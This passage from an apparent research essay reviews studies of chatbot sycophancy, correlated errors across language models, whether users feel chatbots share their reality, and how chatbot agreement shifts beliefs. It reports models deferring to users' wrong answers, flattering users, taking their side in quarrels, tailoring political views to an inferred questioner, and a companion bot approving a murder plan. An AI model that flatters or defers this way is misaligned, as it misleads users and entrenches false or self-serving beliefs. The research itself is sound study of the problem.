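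These figures give rough likelihood ratios if we assume that each model would answer 90% of questions correctly by itself, switches to the user's answer at its measured rate whether the user is right or wrong, and never makes the user's mistake independently. Opus 5 would then agree with a correct user 92% of the time and an incorrect one 21% of the time, a ratio of about 4.4. Sonnet 5 would agree 98% and 78% of the time, a ratio of about 1.25. If someone were 60% confident in an answer, Opus 5's agreement would raise their confidence to 87%, while Sonnet 5's would raise it to only 65%. Agreement from two models made by the same company could therefore differ in its value as evidence about as much as agreement from the friend and the chatbot in the example, even if both models knew the same amount.

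Shapira and colleagues also found that the models went along with users about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer. They conclude that the models give a user's assertion too much weight as evidence, rather than mainly trying to please her. Deferring less also meant missing more corrections. When suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy instead of from the user, Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of them and Opus 5 only 27%, although half would have corrected a mistake.

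Personal conflicts differ from exam questions, which have answers that a model may know. The nearest evidence on such conflicts comes from *ELEPHANT* (2025), which compared older models' verdicts with those of people on an internet forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. On average, the models failed to blame the writer in 44% of the cases where the human consensus did. Google's Gemini failed to do so in only 18%, but it also blamed 47% of the writers whom people had cleared. If we treat the consensus as the truth, Gemini cleared 53% of innocent writers and 18% of guilty ones, a ratio of about 2.9. Its reassurance was some evidence of innocence because it gave it sparingly, but this strictness also led it to blame many people who had done nothing wrong.

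### Several sources

If two friends listen to the hum separately, and each is right 80% of the time, their agreement with the woman multiplies her odds by 4 twice, raising her confidence from 60% to 96%. This calculation assumes that the friends are conditionally independent: once we know whether she is right, one friend's answer doesn't help predict the other's. If the second friend simply repeats the first, his likelihood ratio is 1, and she should stay at the 86% she reached after the first friend's answer.

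Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that an opinion can sometimes add evidence even if it depends entirely on another. He calls the view that it never can the non-independence principle. One possible exception to the principle is a follower who is good at choosing whom to follow, because that follower's choice is evidence that the first source is reliable.

Most real sources are somewhere between independence and repetition. For numerical estimates, there is a simple way to measure how much the overlap costs. Suppose n estimates have errors with the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is

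(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. If we set the two equal and solve for m, we get the effective number of sources:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more sources with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent sources can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.7.

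### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

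Later studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, among 15 models, those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer in 10 of the 15 cases where both were wrong, about twice as often as expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but both models tended to be confident in the errors they shared.

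Several studies report correlations, from which we can calculate the effective number. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 fairly small models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two replies was better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) covers predictions about shares, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares models' performance on 62 tasks.

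| Study | Sources compared | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one small model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different small models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from five small models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
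| Kohli | 9 models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| *Response drift* | Claude and Gemini | 0.12 | 1.8 |

Magnus was therefore mostly right that asking several chatbots adds little, and almost entirely right about asking the same one repeatedly. The share predictions are an extreme case. If three models nearly always predict a rise, they will usually agree even when prices fall and all three are wrong.

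In the last row's comparison, Claude and Gemini performed best and had nearly unrelated errors, while the other models' errors correlated at 0.90 on average. This conflicts with the finding that better models share more mistakes, but it concerns only one pair of models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as among three versions of Gemini (0.40).

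Some of the measured overlap may not be error. In Kohli's study, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so if the models all read a sentence differently from most people, that counted as a shared mistake. The human annotators weren't fully independent either. Kohli puts their effective number at 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the set of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

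Agreement can still be useful evidence when the effective number is low, because that number doesn't measure how accurate the sources are. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. That is good evidence, though far below the 99.99% that independent judges of the same quality would have achieved. Agreement can be even stronger evidence on problems with definite answers. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. In one of the six, they calculated the right energy but gave it per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram.

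Researchers wrote the questions in these tests, so the results don't capture errors caused by a user's incomplete description. A woman who asks five chatbots about the hum in her kitchen will probably paste the same description into each. If she has left out that the noise stops whenever the neighbours go away, all five will lack that fact, however differently their developers trained them. Their errors could then be more strongly correlated than any measured on exam questions.

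A less expert source can be worth adding if it makes different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without the weaker models, so independence doesn't always make up for lower accuracy. But a neighbour who comes over and listens may help the woman more than a sixth chatbot, even if he knows much less about compressors, as long as he didn't get his opinion from a chatbot.

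## Do people experience a chatbot as someone who shares their reality?

Agreement makes most people feel surer before they work out how much it should count. When someone hears a hum and a friend says "yes, I hear it too," the person feels surer at once because they assume the friend is hearing it as well. Whether a chatbot's agreement can have the same effect depends on what the user thinks is behind its words. For each of the four conditions in the 2009 definition of shared reality, what a chatbot has can differ from what its user perceives.

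### Inner states, and what they are about

Shared reality involves having inner states in common, and it isn't clear that a chatbot has any. In *Speaking to No One*, Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026) assume without argument that it has no experiences or understanding. The definition of shared reality doesn't require settling this question, since a person can share a reality with someone who doesn't actually agree with her. But she must infer an inner state from what the other party does. In an example from Echterhoff and colleagues, two people applauding the same politician share a reality only if each takes the other's clapping as approval.

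Users seem reluctant to infer that a chatbot shares their feelings. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants described a chatbot's empathy as a simulation. Most accepted that it could recognise an emotion and respond well to it, but not that it could feel the emotion with them or care. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, though, people who talked to a deliberately warm chatbot credited it with more capacity for emotion than people who talked to a factual one. The default version was rated about as low as the factual one.

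Feelings are only one kind of inner state, though. Someone may be certain that ChatGPT can't be angry with her sister and still think it has judged her sister's behaviour, much as a chess player says that the computer "thinks" her bishop is in trouble. She might then feel that ChatGPT shares her judgment, though not her anger.

A user might also take a chatbot's verdict as the view of people in general, because a language model learns from what many people have written. In a 2007 experiment, participants who knew one listener's attitude but never got to write to him showed no bias in memory. When three listeners held the same attitude, the bias appeared even without a message. If a user takes a chatbot's opinion as that of many people, it may therefore affect her more than one acquaintance's would, but nobody has tested this.

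The inner states must also be about the same thing. According to Echterhoff and colleagues, listeners tend to assume that a speaker is referring to what they have in mind, and between people they are often right. A user who complains about her sister will assume that the reply is about her sister, but the chatbot has only her account of the sister. Osler gives the example of asking Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother has hidden in a Swiss vault. Claude takes the family situation as given and suggests talking to the mother or finding a lawyer.

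A reply like "That sounds exhausting" matches the user's mood without saying who was at fault. Echterhoff and colleagues proposed an experiment in which some participants would tell a dissatisfied listener what they thought of a colleague, while others would only try to match the listener's mood. They predicted a stronger effect on memory in the first group. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that offers sympathy but no opinion should do less to settle the user's view of her sister, unless the user takes the sympathy as agreement.

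### Motives, and the trouble with flattery

A person who turns to a chatbot because she can't tell whether her boss was rude to her has the epistemic motive the definition requires. Self-doubt may make her especially open to sharing the chatbot's view. In another experiment that Echterhoff and colleagues review, participants received made-up results from a test of how well they judged people. Those who heard they had done badly later remembered a man much as they had described him to their audience, while those who heard they had done well did not.

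The relational motive, the wish to feel connected, is less common but not rare. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models. Of the 1,000 such users it questioned, 31% consider the AI a friend, according to the university's summary, although 59% would rather talk with friends or family.

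A chatbot that adapts its opinions to the user is most like an employee who adopts the boss's opinions in the hope of a raise. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) analyses 30,990 answers that six leading models gave to political questionnaires. The models leaned left by default and moved right when the prompt suggested a conservative questioner, but moved much less when it suggested a progressive one. The paper compares this with the way people adapt a description to their audience. Because the user is the audience here, the result can't show what happens to the user's own beliefs. But a conservative and a progressive may each find that the same model seems to see politics somewhat as they do.

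That impression is fragile. The sister whose brother copied her every nod felt mocked because she could tell he was copying. A chatbot that calls every idea brilliant and repeats the user's phrases invites the same suspicion. Agreement should be more convincing if it looks independent. If the chatbot corrects one detail of the user's story before taking her side, she has some reason to think it would have objected if she were wrong, whether or not it would have.

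The laboratory evidence for this prediction is indirect. In one experiment, the saying-is-believing effect disappeared when the experimenter bluntly instructed participants to take the audience's attitude into account. They could see that the agreement came from the instruction and not from a shared view. But these participants were adapting to their audience, whereas a flattering chatbot adapts to the user.

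The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* reports survey data showing that people more prone to delusional ideas were more likely to use AI to validate beliefs that those around them had dismissed (a correlation of 0.37). They were also more likely to feel "patronized" (0.39) and "suspicious" (0.365) when the AI always supported them. The project suggests that support seems insincere when the AI never pushes back. But people prone to delusions may be more suspicious of everyone, and these users evidently kept using AI. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants gave low ratings to an extra-sycophantic model, which is better evidence that flattery can fail to please users, because the researchers controlled how sycophantic the model was.

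### Three accounts of what the chatbot is to its user

To explain why a chatbot's agreement can feel social, Osler starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend over a person and the things she uses. The best-known example is Otto, a fictional man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what remembering does for other people. Osler treats this as a matter of degree, with a tool becoming more fully part of someone's thinking the more easily she can reach it, the more she trusts it and the better it fits her. A chatbot that keeps her past conversations can be easy to reach, trusted and well fitted to her.

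Other people can also be part of someone's thinking. When a long-married couple try to remember an old holiday, each may add what the other has forgotten and confirm that this is how it was, which a notebook can't do. Osler argues that a chatbot combines the roles of tool and partner. It helps a user put her account together and, as what Osler calls a "quasi-Other", also seems to confirm it. As a tool, it may introduce a mistake, such as telling her that she visited Tate Modern last week when she went to Tate Britain, an example Osler gave in Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI Psychosis*. As an apparent partner, it may confirm a mistake that she brought to the conversation.

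People can say "you" to a chatbot and experience the exchange as social even when they are quite sure that it isn't conscious. Osler's most extreme case is Jaswant Singh Chail, whose Replika companion approved of his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, but she intends her argument to cover ordinary users too. She allows that the effect varies with the task, and that asking for computer code may not feel social while talking about one's day often will.

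*She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) describes users of both ChatGPT and Replika who felt deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it was sentient. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), which covers romantic relationships with AI, one participant said of her companion, "When he makes promises, I know he cannot fulfill them", and said she scolds him for it. Another was astonished that the AI's thoughts seemed so close to those of someone from real life, and felt she had found a soulmate. Participants in such studies have unusually strong ties to chatbots, so these interviews show that people can feel close to a chatbot while recognizing its limits, but they don't show that this is common.

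Osler's main difficulty is explaining why an as-if partner should change what someone really believes. Readers talk about characters in novels as if they were people, but a reader doesn't become surer that her boss was rude because Elizabeth Bennet would have thought so. Perhaps users trust a chatbot's agreement because they think it is well informed, as they would trust a good encyclopedia. The quasi-Other would then explain nothing. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, offers a partial reply. A chatbot can answer a user's messages and adapt to her history, which a fictional character can't do, so the comparison with novels is much weaker. The encyclopedia explanation is still possible, because Osler's examples never separate the effect of a chatbot's apparent knowledge from that of its apparent companionship.

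Brosnahan and Lipińska start from the same mixture and regard it as unstable. They call the conflict between the appearance of a partner and the absence of anyone there "ontological dissonance". They write that most users resolve it by treating the system as a tool, but that this is harder for people who are isolated or in distress. For them, leaving the conversation may feel like ending a relationship, while staying means setting aside what they know about the system. Brosnahan and Lipińska call this a double bind, a term from 1950s psychiatry for a situation in which someone faces incompatible demands and can't comfortably leave. Some users may escape it by reinterpreting the evidence. In an illustrative exchange, a model explains that it doesn't understand things as people do and follows certain guidelines. The user concludes that it must be "restricted", taking the disclaimer as a sign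 that somebody is there.

This explains why disclaimers sometimes fail. But Brosnahan and Lipińska say their argument is philosophical, not empirical, and the interviews cast doubt on its central premise. The woman who scolds her companion for promises it can't keep doesn't seem caught in a contradiction. If, as Osler holds, people can treat something as a partner without believing it is one, most of them may have no conflict to resolve. Researchers could test the two accounts by reminding attached users, at random moments, that they are talking to a program. If Brosnahan and Lipińska are right, the reminders should cause strain or prompt stories about a hidden mind. The reminders should change little on Osler's account, since the users already knew.

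An older proposal, *The Participation Game* (Kennedy and Phillips, 2023), sets the question of minds aside. It suggests a variant of a parlour game as a successor to Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human. In the new game, players draw a letter and name a word beginning with it for each of about a dozen categories, such as foods or films. They then argue over doubtful answers and vote on them. An approved word earns two points if nobody else chose it and one point if others did. At least one player is a machine, and everyone knows which. To do well, the machine must persuade people to stretch a category, say by accepting "fog" as a colour. Kennedy and Phillips think machines could influence the categories people live by in much the same way, without passing for human or understanding anything as humans do.

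The proposal comes without data, and influencing a shared view is also different from sharing it. Dictionaries influence how people classify things, but nobody feels in tune with a dictionary. In the game, the other players decide whether fog is a colour, and they may end up sharing a reality only with one another. This objection narrows the proposal but also shows why it matters. Suppose two colleagues each describe the same manager to a chatbot, and both come away with the word "gaslighting". At lunch they may quickly agree that he gaslights people, and each will take the agreement as coming from a friend. Even if neither of them has ever experienced the chatbot as a partner, it has helped to build their shared reality.

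### What experiments and surveys have measured

In *On the Same Page*, Liang and Banks (2025) came close to asking users directly whether they experience a chatbot as sharing their reality. They had 162 ChatGPT users (average age 26) paste in part of a real conversation, randomly assigning each person to choose a successful or an unsuccessful one. Participants then described in their own words the ways they and the AI seemed to understand the situation similarly and differently.

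Liang and Banks sorted the answers into eight themes. Five came up in both sets: grasping what the other means, working towards the same goal in the same way, keeping the conversation flowing, producing satisfactory results, and taking account of context. The other three came up only where understanding seemed to differ: the AI's lack of human-like abilities, its technical limits, and the user's suspicion of its responses.

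Most of this concerns whether the software performed its task. One participant felt that ChatGPT had tackled a problem "in the same way that I would've approached it", which is closer to shared reality, while others said that their perspective or emotional understanding differed from the AI's. The questions also assumed that the AI seemed to understand in some way, so we can't tell from the answers how many users would have described it that way unprompted.

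Closeness is easier to measure, and Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, compared it experimentally. Their 492 participants, all students in Germany, spent about 15 minutes online exchanging answers with a partner whose answers had been written in advance. Some discussed light topics and others more personal ones, such as their most treasured memory. Six students had written one set of the partner's answers in a laboratory, and Google's PaLM 2 model had written the other in February 2024, in the voices of six fictional students. Short random delays made the exchange seem live. Afterwards, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost merged.

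| Topics | What participants believed the partner was | Closeness, human-written answers | Closeness, AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Personal | Human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Personal | AI | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The figures in the last row are calculated from the averages Kleinert and colleagues published for the combined groups. On personal topics, students who believed they were talking to a person felt closer to their partner when an AI, rather than a person, had written the answers. The effect was modest, at roughly a third of a standard deviation. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. On light topics, the difference was in the opposite direction but was not statistically significant.

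Believing that the partner was an AI lowered average closeness on personal topics from 4.17 to 3.72, whether a human or an AI had written the answers. Participants who believed this also wrote less, about 182 words instead of 198. Even so, their closeness to the supposed AI rose by about a point during the conversation. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", and the results in the table fit this. But the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155), so AI-written answers may keep some of their advantage when people know an AI wrote them.

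The AI label may also have had an unusual meaning in this experiment. Participants who expected an AI met a partner with a name, a home town and a degree subject, and read about its most treasured memory. They had better reason to find these personal details hollow than someone who talks to an ordinary chatbot about their own day. The partner's answers were also written in advance, so they never responded to or agreed with anything a participant wrote. The experiment shows that people can come to feel close to a partner they believe is an AI, but it doesn't show that they feel the partner sees the world as they do.

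An AI label can also increase influence. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, people glanced at 12 faces and judged whether they looked happier or sadder on average. A first group chose "sadder" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI that learned from their answers exaggerated this bias, choosing "sadder" about 65% of the time. New participants then gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change their minds. They switched about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, compared with roughly a tenth when another person disagreed. Their own first answers also drifted towards "sadder" during the session. Glickman and Sharot attribute the AI's greater influence both to its exaggerated bias and to the way people perceive AI.

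This AI was an image classifier that said nothing and had processed the faces itself, so participants could reasonably expect it to be good at averaging them. A user has no such reason to trust a chatbot that has only her account of a quarrel, though she may trust it somewhat anyway. Together with the Freiburg results, the experiment suggests that the two motives behind shared reality can operate separately with machines, so people may feel less connected to an AI than to a person and still defer to it more. Among humans, deference alone was not enough to change memory. A chatbot might be like the company board member, whose attitude shaped students' descriptions but not their memories, or like the student temp, whose attitude shaped both.

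### The missing experiment

The saying-is-believing procedure could settle this, but no published experiment appears to have used an AI as the audience. No one seems to have measured generalized shared reality with a chatbot either. Liang and Banks have since developed a questionnaire on perceived shared understanding with AI. It would be a useful addition, but it covers something closer to successful communication than to shared reality.

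The basic version would need four groups, with an audience that is either a fellow student or a chatbot and either likes or dislikes Michael. The chatbot could have formed its opinion from, say, a year of Michael's messages to his project group. The rest of the procedure would be the usual one, and all participants would hear that the audience had identified Michael. If participants adapt their descriptions to the chatbot's opinion but their memories don't shift to match, they are treating it as earlier participants treated the board member. If their memories do shift, a chatbot can be a partner in shared reality in the sense psychologists have used for decades.

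The study would have to be much larger than the original ones. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or 800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the student's attitude affects memory by 0.4 standard deviations more than the chatbot's does. A practical advantage of an AI audience is that it can really exist. Participants could exchange messages with it, so fewer should doubt the set-up than in the study by Pinelli and colleagues.

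Their two-audience design could also compare the influence of a person and a chatbot more directly. Each participant would describe Michael to a student who likes him and a chatbot that doesn't, or the other way round, and both audiences would identify him. If the participant's memory of Michael then leans towards one audience's opinion, that audience had more influence.

Further groups could test the idea about flattery and the encyclopedia objection to Osler. In one group, the chatbot would state an opinion of Michael before reading the description. In another, it would visibly adopt the participant's opinion. If perceived copying destroys the sense of sharing, only the first chatbot should make participants surer of their view, even if both use the same words. To separate companionship from knowledge, researchers could present one system as a conversation partner and another as a database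 that returns an assessment. Both would give the same text and have the same stated accuracy.

Researchers would need to check the existing scale for generalized shared reality before using it with chatbot users. Its statement about developing a joint perspective makes sense for a chatbot, but the one about thinking of things at the same time hardly does, because a chatbot usually waits for the user to finish before it replies. A low score might then reflect the turn-taking rather than the relationship, so researchers would first have to confirm that people rating a chatbot understand the statements the same way as people rating a friend.

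## What happens to a belief when a chatbot agrees with it?

Several large experiments have measured how people's beliefs and decisions change after a chatbot supports them, and the results seem to conflict. In some, people became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace with whoever they had quarrelled with. In another, people who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together, even though the chatbot favoured each person's side. Nobody has yet tested whether describing someone to a chatbot changes how people remember that person.

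### Growing surer without learning anything

A chatbot can mislead someone through the examples it picks, even if it doesn't flatter her or tell her anything false. Suppose a woman asks whether films are getting longer, and the chatbot mentions a very long recent film. If she had asked whether they are getting shorter, it would have mentioned a short one. Neither film is good evidence, because the chatbot chose it to fit her question.

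Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves what happens to an idealised user in this position. She starts with some evidence, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability, p(h | d₀). She then tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h*, and her chance of choosing it equals the probability she gives it. The chatbot replies with an example, d₁, of the kind one would expect if h* were true. She doesn't know this and treats the example as a fair sample of the world, so by Bayes' rule her new belief in h is

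p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σₖ p(d₁ | k) p(k | d₀),

where k runs over all the hypotheses she is considering.

To find the average belief of many such users, we multiply this by the chance that the chatbot gives each example, then add up the results for all possible examples. A user names hypothesis k with probability p(k | d₀), and the chatbot then gives the example with probability p(d₁ | k). The chance of the example is therefore Σₖ p(d₁ | k) p(k | d₀), which is exactly the denominator above. The two cancel, leaving

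average new belief in h = Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀),

where the sum runs over the possible examples, whose probabilities under h add up to 1. The average belief has not moved, because the chatbot took its examples from what the users already believed.

A chatbot that agrees with its users can change what each of them believes without changing the average. Suppose 100 people are each 60% sure that films are getting longer and 40% sure that they are getting shorter. Sixty of them ask the chatbot about films getting longer and 40 ask about films getting shorter, and it gives each person an example as if their guess were true. If films are getting longer, a new film has a 75% chance of being longer than the old average, and if they are getting shorter, it has a 25% chance. The chatbot will therefore mention a long film to 45 of the 60 and to 10 of the 40. The 55 people who hear about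 a long film become 82% sure that films are getting longer, while the other 45 become 67% sure that they are getting shorter. Everyone now favours one answer more strongly than anyone did before, but the average belief that films are getting longer is still 60%.

If 100 people each keep asking the same question, about 60 will end up almost certain that films are getting longer and about 40 almost certain of the opposite, whatever the truth is. A chatbot that picked films at random would eventually lead all of them to the right answer.

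The proof holds even if the user isn't vain and doesn't prefer good news, but she must take the examples at face value, since someone who knew how the chatbot chose them would ignore them. It also requires people to name hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them. If all 100 people asked about the answer they thought more likely, their average belief that films are getting longer would rise from 60% to 70% after one example. That would bring them closer to the truth only if films really are getting longer.

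### The number-rule experiment

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Most proposed sets that fitted their guess. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" would try 8-10-12 and learn that it followed the rule, but the actual rule was only that the numbers had to increase.

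Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supply the examples. Their 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. They did this three times, with a new example from the chatbot each time. The table covers four of the five groups.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
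|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without instructions (the unmodified chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

About 94% of the people who used the unmodified chatbot finished with a wrong answer, but their average confidence rose slightly. Those who saw random examples did best and lost most of their confidence. That loss was largely appropriate, because about 70% of them were still wrong.

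The fifth group's chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which examples to give. In this group, 11.8% of participants found the rule, about twice the share with the unmodified chatbot. The difference may be due to chance, but the result doesn't suggest that flattery kept people from finding the rule.

The experiment is weaker evidence about agreement than the fivefold difference suggests. Its most direct test compares examples that fit the participant's guess with examples that contradict it, and the difference (8.4% against 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The fivefold difference comes from a comparison the researchers had not planned as a main test. Random examples also have an advantage unrelated to agreement, since one example can rule out several guesses at once. The set 2-8-14 contradicts "going up by two" but still fits "increasing even numbers",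 while a random set such as 40-6-18 rules out both.

People also dropped out at different rates. In the random group, 16.1% left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples always fitted. If the most confused people gave up, the random examples would look more helpful than they were. Dropout probably can't explain the whole result, though. Even if a fifth of the random group had left and all of them would have failed, about 24% of the whole group would have found the rule, four times the figure for the unmodified chatbot.

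### Agreement about a quarrel

Most people care more about whether they were right in a quarrel than about a number rule. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from an internet forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

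Their best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to Stanford (2026), where most of the team works, this figure comes from the advice requests and the forum posts. The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the chart shows each model's difference from that rate, which averages 48. In percentage points, that would mean the models endorsed about 87% of actions, compared with about 58% if the 48 were a relative increase.

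These percentages count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. When a chatbot takes a side, it usually takes the user's, but most of its advice may take no explicit side, since the typical model clearly approved or disapproved in only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. On the forum posts, the models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the forum had blamed the writer, so every disagreement with the forum counted as excessive support. A model that made random mistakes would therefore also have looked sycophantic.

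Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the other, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a supportive or a critical chatbot for eight turns. Participants in all three experiments rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after support than after criticism.

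| Conflict | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people talked about their own lives, but still substantial. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after support. The critical replies mentioned the other person's point of view more often, which might partly explain the difference.

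The experiment with labels bears on whether a chatbot's agreement can affect people who don't see it as a partner. Participants trusted the reply more and rated it more highly when they thought a person had written it, but the label made no detectable difference to how much support affected their sense of being right. Support had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. This fits the idea that people accept a chatbot's agreement mainly because they think it is a good judge, though it doesn't rule out that a sense of companionship also plays a part.

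Every participant in the experiments received either support or criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from support making people more self-righteous rather than from criticism making them humbler.

There was also no independent judgment of who was right in the participants' real conflicts, so some of these people may have been right not to apologise. According to an earlier version of the article (2025), the researchers asked for fairly minor and ambiguous conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone and partly because ambiguity leaves room for beliefs to change. The results may therefore not apply to a quarrel in which someone has held a firm view for years.

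### Agreement about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison with people who received neither support nor criticism. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026). Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version instructed to validate their views, and some with a version instructed to question them. The rest chatted about owning cats and dogs. All of them rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation.

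In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the chat about pets did. These changes are small, but they came from one short conversation on a subject many Americans already have firm opinions about.

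The ordinary GPT-4o did not significantly increase the extremity of people's beliefs, which the researchers had not expected. This is easy to miss in the paper's summary, which reports the effects of "sycophantic chatbots". Those chatbots were instructed to flatter, so their effects show what a company could produce by making its product more agreeable, not what the ordinary product was already doing. The ordinary model may still have had an effect, but probably a small one.

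The last of the three experiments, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effect of a flattering chatbot's facts from the effect of its validation. Some versions used facts to support or challenge people's views, while others offered only validation or disagreement. When the chatbot used facts, people who received support ended up more extreme than people who were challenged, but there was no such difference without facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

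This agrees with the number-rule experiment, where the chatbot's choice of examples seems to have mattered more than its praise. A user who is on guard against compliments may therefore overlook the chatbot's choice of evidence. If she asks for the case for gun control and gets five accurate statistics in its favour, the reply won't sound like flattery.

### When agreement brings people closer together

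In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings moved closer together after talking to a chatbot, even though about 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. If one-sided facts push people towards extremes, they should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result, and 82% expected people to move apart.

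Each participant made ten decisions from the set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of their decisions without any AI, another third after spending two and a half to four minutes with an ordinary chatbot, and the rest after talking with a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

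Among people who used no AI, those leaning towards a higher answer chose answers 1.03 standard deviations above those leaning lower. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.81. Both sides moved by about the same amount. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten of them. The gap widened most clearly when people decided how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

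The size of the effect depends partly on how one measures three decisions that had only two options. Someone leaning towards one option can only keep it or switch to the other, so even a random change of mind counts as moving closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty instead of their choices for these decisions, the overall reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations (in an analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks). That is still the opposite of what most of the experts predicted, but the experts were asked about sycophancy just before they gave their predictions, which may have made them expect more harm.

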